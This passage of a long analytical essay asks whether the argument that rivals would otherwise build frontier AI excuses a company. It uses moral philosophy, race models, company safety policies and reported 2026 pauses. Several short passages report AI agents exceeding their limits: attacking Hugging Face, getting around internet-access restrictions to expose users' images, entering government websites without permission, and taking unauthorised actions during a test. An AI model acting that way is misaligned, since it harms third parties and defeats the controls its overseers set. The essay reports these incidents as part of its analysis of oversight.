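The weak version claims only that it makes no difference who builds the system. The strong version claims that our company is more careful than whoever would replace it, so the world is safer if we build. The two are easy to confuse, but they need different support. The weak version depends heavily on premise 3, because its only defense of building is that it does no extra harm. The strong version barely needs that premise, since hardly anyone denies that reducing the total danger counts in favor of an act. But it requires that the company be safer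 than its rivals and that its presence not make them more dangerous.

Premise 1 is vague about timing. If the nearest rival is two months behind, a company that stops gives the world at least two more months, and perhaps longer if the rival has been copying its models. That difference is small, but the weak version holds only if there is no difference.

It may also be false that someone else will build it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead companies either to rush deployment or to delay it. When the first company to deploy gains an advantage, companies deploy too early, especially if their technologies are very similar. But a company may also wait for a rival to deploy first and reveal whether the technology is safe. If every company is waiting for another to go first, no rival is about to replace a company that stops. In *Who Should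 Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation can change what companies gain by racing.

### George and the other chemist

The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells a case that the philosopher described in 1973. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health, has small children and cannot find work. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man replies that the work will go on without George, and that the next candidate has no scruples and will pursue it with much more zeal.

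If only results matter, George should take the job, since his family would gain and the research would slow down. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse. He believed that people's decisions should come from their own deepest commitments, which he called integrity. If George must abandon his commitments whenever a more zealous chemist turns up, his conduct depends on other people's plans. People who judge only by results can also count remote effects. George might be miserable in the laboratory, or his example might encourage others to take similar jobs. But George's reason for refusing was not that he predicted bad results.

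Integrity can give a researcher a good reason to turn down work at an AI company, but it gives a company's board less reason to withdraw if the strong version of the argument is true. If withdrawing raised the risk of extinction from 10% to 15%, 400 million more people would die on average so that the board could avoid complicity.

However, the laboratory in George's case has only one vacancy, so by taking it he keeps the zealous chemist out and can then work as slowly as he dares. Starting an AI company does not stop others from building AI. OpenAI went on building after Anthropic opened, and Anthropic had to build nearly as fast to have any influence on the race. A company is in George's position only to the extent that its success keeps customers, researchers or chips from a more dangerous rival.

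### Small differences and no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He observed that most people do not take "someone else will" very seriously. But the excuse is hard to refute, especially for anyone who thinks moral decisions should depend mainly or entirely on their consequences.

He also discussed people who claim that their contribution is too small to matter. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) lists his best-known example, the baked bean bandits. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit stole one bowl, each would clearly leave one person hungry. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can say that nobody would notice the loss of a single bean.

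Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, which adds up to one whole lunch, even if nobody could notice that share. The principle applies when harm grows in steps too small to notice, but not when nothing happens until the total reaches a threshold, as with one vote in an election won by thousands.

A company that says leaving the race would make no difference often means that the difference would be small. If leaving lowered the chance of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, it would still prevent eight million deaths on average.

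The bandit example does not settle the case of true replacement. A bandit who stays at home leaves every villager with one more bean, but if a reserve bandit took his place, his absence would help nobody. One reply comes from Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who used his Nobel lecture to urge ordinary people to refuse to take part in lies, even if lies came to rule the world. As an absolute rule, this would forbid a company to build even if its refusal made everyone less safe. It is more plausible as a tie-breaker, under which a company should leave the wrong to somebody else if the outcome is the same either way. The tie-breaker is enough to defeat the weak version of the argument, but it does not affect the strong version, in which the outcomes differ.

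Fairness is another reason to hold back, even when doing so changes nothing. Glover distinguished someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others work harder, from someone who does not vote. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) answers that failing to do your part can be unfair even if it burdens nobody. Once several AI companies have agreed to slow down, one that kept racing would be unfairly taking advantage of the others' restraint. Racing when nobody else is holding back is much less clearly unfair, because there is no joint effort to contribute to.

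### What each does and what all do together

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made him worse off than he would otherwise have been. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit's answer was that an act that harms nobody by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He defined the people who together do the harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently.

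If Parfit is right, premise 3 is false. Suppose that only three companies can build a system that would cause a catastrophe, and each is about to build one. They could prevent the catastrophe by all stopping, but each can truthfully say, as each shooter can, that stopping alone would save nobody. As more companies become able to build the system, it gets harder to get them all to stop, but the others' guilt does not excuse any of them.

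Parfit's principle is less useful against the strong version of the argument. A shooter who holds fire does not make the victim's death more likely, whereas a careful company that withdraws might leave people in more danger. The companies are doing something terrible together, which gives each a reason to seek a joint halt but not to withdraw on its own.

Parfit also described a rescue in which replacement makes a good act less valuable. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners, and five are available, including me. I could join the rescue, or I could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. I should go elsewhere, because the other four will save the miners without me.

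The same reasoning applies to benefits. If an AI company disowns the whole risk because a rival would build the same system six months later, it cannot take credit for the whole benefit. The rival's system would also help to find the same cures, so the company's contribution to medicine is to make them available roughly six months sooner.

### How a race erodes safety

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about how competitors behave, which economists and philosophers have modelled. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

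A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/*n*. The teams are in equilibrium, meaning that none can gain by changing its choice alone, when the gain equals the loss:

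*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and with their enmity (*e*). It falls as *μ* rises, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weak teams take fewer precautions. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With *μ* at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

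| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Information about capability raises the danger because a team that learns it is weak cuts safety to stay in the race, and so does a leader that learns it has a close rival. However, extra teams can reduce the danger if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. With the importance of capability (*μ*) at 5 and enmity between teams at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%.

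Usually, though, the remaining teams become more careful when one leaves. If each team knows its own capability, *μ* is 2 and enmity is 1, going from three teams to two lowers the risk from 50% to 33%. A team with no rivals would have no reason to skimp on safety.

Enmity creates a further problem for the strong version of the replacement argument. Anyone who makes that argument believes a rival's success would be bad, and in the model, the more strongly a team believes this, the fewer precautions it takes. However, the strong version depends on some teams disliking disaster more than others, whereas the model's teams differ in capability but all dislike disaster equally.

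### Later models

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and over 99% of the time if *m* is 10. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. The calming effect is stronger unless small leads decide the race, so public information is usually safer than private information, contrary to what the earlier model found for intense rivalries.

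Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that the United States built the atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Newsweek reported in 1947 that Albert Einstein would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. The best-known use of the replacement argument therefore relied on a false belief about Germany's progress.

The finding that more competitors make a race more dangerous has held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though building the system has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe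 would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Leaving the race would not protect any one of these firms, but all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not deter the racers, because it cancels out of their calculations. Suppose a company values winning over losing at 10 points and avoiding a catastrophe at 10,000. If the catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins, it doesn't affect the comparison, and the company races to gain the 10 points. But this holds only if the company has no effect on the danger. If holding back lowered the chance of catastrophe by just over 0.1 percentage points, even a selfish company would do better to hold back.

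*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which restraint does have an effect. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to advance, while a safety threshold, representing for example the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm passes the threshold. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. If the danger is high, the leader pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, both patterns are possible.

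In that middle range, two firms can sustain restraint if each expects it of the other, but they will race if each expects a race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the popular comparison with a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The comparison fails for a company that would rather nobody built the system than win with a serious chance of killing everyone, because that company would hold back if it could be sure its rivals would too. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

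Both sides can be partly right about whether one company's restraint matters, because its rivals may continue while the restraint still removes a good part of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal companies that spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one of them almost stops, the others cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three showed the same restraint, it would fall to 6%. With only two companies racing from the start, the risk would be 53%. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario, so these figures illustrate the point and are not forecasts.

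People playing a simplified race behave somewhat like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. Raising the maximum risk to the players themselves from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference to their choices, and neither did their general attitude to risk. Both results contradicted the researchers' advance predictions. The findings about rivals were exploratory and need to be replicated.

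### A careful company and its rival

Now suppose two companies do differ in how careful they are. The careful company's system would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe if it came first, and its rival's would carry 15%. Each company is equally likely to win, and only the winner's system matters. If the careful company stays in the race, the risk is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. If it leaves, the rival wins and the risk is 15%, unless the rival takes more care without a competitor. Leaving lowers the risk only if that extra care brings the rival's risk below 10%.

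In general, if the careful company would win the race with probability *p*, and the risk is *a* if it wins and *b* if its rival wins, leaving the race is better when doing so lowers the rival's risk by more than *p*(*b* − *a*).

| Careful company's chance of winning | Risk if it stays | Fall in the rival's risk that makes leaving better |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | More than 2 points |
| 50% | 10% | More than 5 points |
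| 80% | 7% | More than 8 points |

A company that is unlikely to win the race therefore has a weak case for staying in it, however careful it is. It can strengthen its case by moving faster, but it may then become less careful, and its care was the reason for it to stay. If it raised its chance of winning from 50% to 80% by letting its own risk rise from 5% to 9%, while its rival's risk stayed at 15%, the total risk would rise from 10% to 10.2%.

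The models differ on how much a rival would slow down or take more precautions if a company held back. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lone team takes complete precautions, so the danger would disappear if one of two teams left the race. In Gan's model with two companies, a little restraint by one always makes the other slow down somewhat, because a company that is already ahead has less to gain from extra speed. A real rival might be careless for reasons unrelated to competition, such as a belief that the danger is imaginary. It might also hire the departing company's researchers and go faster.

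The example assumes that only the winner's system is dangerous. That may be true if the first powerful system ends the race, but so far the leading companies have all kept releasing models. If both companies deploy and their risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or about 19%. If the more careful company leaves, the chance falls to 15%, so in this case it makes the world less safe by staying.

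A defender could reply that a careful company's AI may protect people against a careless company's. Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against badly built or misused ones. In this example, staying in the race would be better only if the careful company's system reduced the rival's risk from 15% to below about 10.5%. That is possible, but the company needs evidence that its system would do this, and being careful with its own model does not provide that evidence.

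### Whether careful newcomers slow a race

The history of the leading AI companies suggests that distrust leads to new competitors. Häggström, drawing on *The Compendium* by Connor Leahy and colleagues (2024), describes how DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals and distrusted DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and, later, xAI. Each new company could claim that it was safer than the alternative, but none replaced the company its founders distrusted.

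Newcomers have also made established companies hurry. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about four months Google had released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. We can't know how fast Google would have moved without OpenAI. Still, anyone who argues that a careful newcomer slows the race has to explain why OpenAI sped it up.

Amodei says Anthropic makes AI safer through a "race to the top". By this he means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits have done this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He thinks customers and the media can have the same effect. He also thinks Anthropic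 has lowered the total risk compared with a world without it.

The timing of companies' safety commitments is some evidence for Amodei's account. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied precautions to its models' abilities, and OpenAI and Google published comparable frameworks within eight months. In 2026, shortly after Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But governments were also pressing companies to adopt such measures.

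Amodei admits that leading the field, as part of his "race to the top" strategy, gives a company more influence over others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, objects that Anthropic therefore gets its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, the strategy still works from second place, though less powerfully. If so, it is a reason to stay near the frontier but a weak reason to lead it.

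The practices that have spread so far mostly concern testing and oversight. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes internal controls and outside audits. As Gan notes, the agreement sets no limit on speed. In his model, requiring all companies to spend more on safety reduces the danger, but it also makes them race faster, which cancels part of the improvement.

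Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too. This supports the race-to-the-top idea that one company's caution can spread to others, but not the claim that a careful company has to be in front. The influence comes from committing to go slower, which is hard for a company trying to stay ahead.

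### When every company is the careful one

In the two-company example, the careful company knows that it is the careful one. Real companies have to judge whether they are careful, and each can find reasons to conclude that it is. Their leaders see their own safety work in detail but know their rivals mostly from product launches and scandals. They also stand to earn enormous sums if they conclude that the world needs them to continue. Karpf observes that while Amodei calls for a slower pace, his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

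Suppose that one company carries a 5% risk and the other 15%, but neither knows which is which. If a company stays, the total risk is 10% either way. If it leaves and its rival does not change, the risk is 15% if the company was right to think itself the more careful one and 5% if it was wrong. A company that is 90% sure it is more careful should therefore expect a 14% risk after leaving, and one that is 70% sure should expect 12%. At 50%, the expected risk is 10% whether it stays or leaves, so leaving is better if it eases the competitive pressure even slightly. A company whose rival also claims to be the more careful one, with equal sincerity and similar evidence, should lower its confidence toward 50%.

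In the race experiment, people's position in the race and their opponent's behaviour predicted who would choose unsafe development, but their attitude to risk did not. Even a cautious founder's company may therefore take the same risks as its competitors once it falls behind.

Glover saw that people would rationalise terrible behaviour with specious claims that it made no difference. According to the Pomona notes, he discussed a remedy: letting only a few people know the no-difference argument. It is much too late for that in AI, where the excuse is common knowledge and the people most tempted to misuse it run the companies. Independent evaluation is a more practical remedy. If evaluators with no stake in a company found it safer than its rivals, its claim to be the careful one would deserve much more weight.

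### When the argument excuses a company

The replacement argument can excuse a company if a rival would build an equally capable system at about the same time, that system would be at least as dangerous, and the company's withdrawal would not make anyone slower or more careful. Even then, it excuses only the risk that people would have faced anyway. If the company's system adds to the danger from its rival's, the company is responsible for the added danger.

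More often, a company can show only that competitors are close and that stopping alone would harm it greatly while achieving little. This makes it less blameworthy, because we blame people less for acting badly under pressure they did not create. A company that joined a race late has more right to that leniency than one that started it. But Parfit's shooters would still be doing wrong if each had fired because he expected the other to. Likewise, the companies are together imposing a danger that they could remove if they acted together.

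A company that builds frontier AI only because others will should want a rule that stops them all, and it contradicts itself if it lobbies against one that would work. It should also find out whether its rivals would accept a slowdown. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Altman agreed and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither endorsed a full plan, and their companies kept investing heavily, but a company can no longer assume that nobody else would slow down. If the supposed replacement is a Chinese company, governments would also have to take part in any agreement.

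A company that makes this argument should name the rival it has in mind, estimate how far behind that rival is, and let outsiders check both claims as the race changes. The size of the gap also limits how fast the company may go. If its nearest rival would take six months to build the same system, the argument does not justify releasing the system today. At most, it justifies keeping pace with that rival, so it is weakest for the company in the lead.

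Amodei has promised in writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The replacement argument alone would give a company no reason to stop then, because its rivals would still be building.

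## What a company owes while its rivals continue

A company that cannot end the race by itself can still slow down, either alone or on condition that its rivals do too. Even a company that does neither has some duties that competition hardly affects. It should disclose the dangers it finds in its models, let outsiders evaluate those models, support binding rules for the whole industry, and offer to stop if others will.

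The replacement argument doesn't excuse a company from these duties, because publishing a worrying test result gives a rival very little. Disclosure can still hurt the company if an evaluator leaks a training method or a report alarms customers. A confidentiality agreement can reduce the chance of a leak, and customers who would leave if they knew the risk have a good claim to know about it.

### A game with two companies

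Suppose two companies each choose between restraint and racing without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs measure how good each company's leaders consider each outcome, counting both profit and danger. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above two thirds. At 50%, A expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. At 80%, it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together but only a hare alone. Each company would rather restrain if the other does, and races only because it fears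 that the other will race.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint whatever *p* is. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance is useless because even a company certain that its rival will hold back gains a point by racing. An enforced penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make joint restraint stable, and a penalty of more than 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

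A company that holds back unconditionally may end up with a payoff of 0. It can avoid most of that danger by offering to hold back only as long as its rival does, provided each can quickly see what the other is doing. If company A makes this offer, company B cannot race alone for long, so B is effectively choosing between 4 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. A loses little if B refuses and gains 2 points if B accepts.

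In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement not to race depends on catching cheats in time. Suppose A detects secret racing with probability *d* and then races as well. Cheating is then worth 2*d* + 5(1 − *d*) to B, which is less than the 4 it gets from mutual restraint only if *d* is above one third. Inspection can therefore be imperfect and still deter cheating, but A has little reason to rely on a promise that nobody can check.

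Assurance that rivals will hold back is harder to get when there are more of them. Suppose restraint is worthwhile for a company only if both of its rivals also hold back, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so. The chance that both do is then 64%. For that chance to reach two thirds, each rival would have to be about 82% likely to hold back, or about 90% likely if there were four rivals. A single company that gives no assurance can therefore make the assurances of all the others insufficient.

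An offer that applies only if everyone joins also gives the most reluctant company a veto. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, and *Same Song, New Ticker* called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." A graduated offer would be harder to dismiss. For example, a company could promise to wait two weeks if one named rival does and six weeks if two do.

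### Which game the companies are in

Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote on 30 November 2026 that they would rather never create a superintelligence than create one in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. They ranked restraint above disaster, which people in either game could do. Their statement does not show whether they would race if their rivals held back, which is the difference between the two games.

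They also described how hard it is to make protective decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. Leaders in a stag hunt would talk this way, but so might leaders in a prisoner's dilemma, because they lose nothing by talking about a joint pause.

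Racing alone may pay very well. Dean Ball, a policy analyst quoted by Willison (2026), observes that developers earn back a significant part of a model's enormous cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A company that kept going while its rivals paused would have more of those months. Shareholders who gave little weight to catastrophe might well put the payoff at 5.

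Whether assurance that rivals will also stop is enough to stop a company probably depends on the decision. If its leaders believe that handing AI research over to AI would probably end in disaster, they would not want to win that race alone, and assurance may be enough. The same leaders may consider the next commercial model fairly safe and very profitable, in which case only enforcement would stop them from releasing it. This would explain why they can agree in public about superintelligence while releasing new models every few weeks. A company that cannot tell whether assurance would be enough for its rivals should offer to stop if they do and also support enforcement, which works in either case.

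### Promises with a competitor clause

Companies had included clauses about competitors in their safety policies before 2026. These policies consist largely of if-then commitments, which Karnofsky wants companies to keep improving. Companies can also weaken a commitment when they revise it, and a competitor clause sets out in advance when they may do so.

When OpenAI announced its revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, and it must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

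The clause is most defensible for misuse. If anyone can download a rival's model and get the same help with a cyberattack, OpenAI's refusal to give that help prevents little harm. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second uncontrolled system is a new danger even if the first already exists. This difference matters most for AI that improves itself, which the framework also covers. The condition about overall risk, read strictly, would stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in such a case. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and keeping safeguards slightly stronger than the most careless developer's is a low standard. If every company adopted the clause, all their safeguards could fall to about that level.

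Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the company more discretion. In the February 2025 version, the company described some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols." Google had a fair point, since some protections achieve little unless everyone uses them. But it did not specify which rivals mattered, set a test for their protocols, or commit to announcing a change. Nor did it commit to anything if the others complied, so the statement creates almost no precautionary duty.

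Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to stop training stronger models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but the company would then have to acknowledge the total risk and press the American government to act. The obligation to seek regulation is a good feature because a company that cites its rivals to justify weaker safeguards must also work for a rule that would end the race.

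In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and gave up its general promise to stop development even if its rivals continued. It argued that if only careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk, and it would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

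The new policy is less strict, but it puts the duty to wait on the leading company, which is least able to argue that somebody else would have built the same thing first. It also keeps the duty to disclose. Its weakness is that Anthropic decides whether it is leading and whether the risk is significant. A company that is a few weeks ahead on one index and behind on another could decide either way on whether it is leading.

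Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety policies and follow them, with fines for breaking them. This makes the promises more credible, but it also gives every company a reason to promise less, since a company cannot be fined for using an exception written into its own policy.

### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited its own training even though doing so was expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that on 20 July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company shut down the service that ran code for its training, and later restored it with restrictions. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good results, on its newest models intended for release.

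On 7 August OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company was still holding off on its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and was using smaller runs to look for evidence that the model behaved as intended. Many other jobs involving Astra were also on hold until they could be more strictly isolated from the internet.

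OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training runs that used tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This cost continues for as long as the monitoring does, whereas a pause is temporary.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research." The Next Web adds that OpenAI's computing power moved to other work, so the company lost less than two full weeks of work. Fortune (2026) reports that by early September OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated critical for cyber risk. A pause meant to bring safeguards up to a standard should end once they meet it, so the release does not prove that the pause was a sham, although OpenAI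 set the standard itself and decided when it had met it.

The best argument for continuing is that developers will need powerful, aligned AI for defence. Jakub Pachocki and Amodei both make this argument, but Pachocki, in an essay quoted by Willison, warns against using that need as "an excuse for recklessness." The argument could justify giving defenders early access to Astra, but it is a weaker reason to release the model widely, since attackers can use the model too.

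OpenAI stopped again in September. According to Altman and Brockman, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links the halt to security breaches. In one, an agent got around limits on its internet access, reached a public chatbot service and exposed users' images. Agents had also entered government websites without permission. At the start of December, Webtekno could not tell whether the halt was still in force. OpenAI had since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

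Anthropic also paused work that summer. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute. Two of the three leading companies therefore stopped important work for weeks without any agreement, which makes it hard to argue that competition rules out all unilateral restraint. But both were responding to accidents in their own systems, and a company that repairs a broken safeguard is mostly being prudent. A precautionary duty would have required stronger isolation before the agents escaped.

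### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei asked every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. The one step Anthropic took alone was to let in outsiders he calls embedded evaluators. They check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

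Six researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. This access could matter more than a short delay. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a conditional promise works only if the chance of catching a cheat is better than one in three, and evaluators who can see training runs are well placed to catch one. Unlike a bank supervisor, however, METR has no legal powers and depends on access that Anthropic chose to grant. Evaluators at one company also cannot reassure that company about its rivals.

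Anthropic went further in the second essay, on 30 November. It had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei denying that any security incident prompted the delay, which makes the delay a better example of precaution than the summer's pauses. He would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better.

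The company used the time partly to move engineers from capabilities to safety work. Dozens had already moved, and more than 100 others were to follow, UA.News reports. Staff had also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

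He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks equals about 1.6 points, and continuing research should reduce the loss. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had given up more earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the products then on sale were unaffected. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 three weeks before the second. Any commercial loss from the new delay will come in 2027.

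### Fourteen days, or ninety

Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to give a qualified agency the power to extend that period. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

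How much the wait would slow progress depends on how fast AI can build its successor. The table gives the number of generations per year, assuming that each model is needed to build the next one and that work can begin only when the wait is over.

| Waiting period | Successor takes 180 days | Successor takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| 60 days | 1.5 | 4.1 |
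| 90 days | 1.4 | 3.0 |

The 14-day rule would barely slow progress when each generation takes half a year. A 90-day wait would slow it by a third at that pace, and by three quarters if AI could build a successor in a month. The proposal therefore mainly guards against future acceleration. These figures are upper limits, because the previous model could keep working during the wait and the rule doesn't limit how much each generation can improve.

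Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI made a similar criticism to TechCrunch, Common Dreams reports, saying that the proposed waits were too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration. Amodei's last principle might address this, because it would let regulators block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. But Amodei proposed no threshold values. Until somebody does, nobody can tell whether the law would restrain companies much more than they already restrain themselves.

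The exemption for safety research is another weak point. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides whether such work counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators could check that decision if the company lets them see the research plans.

### What the rivals did

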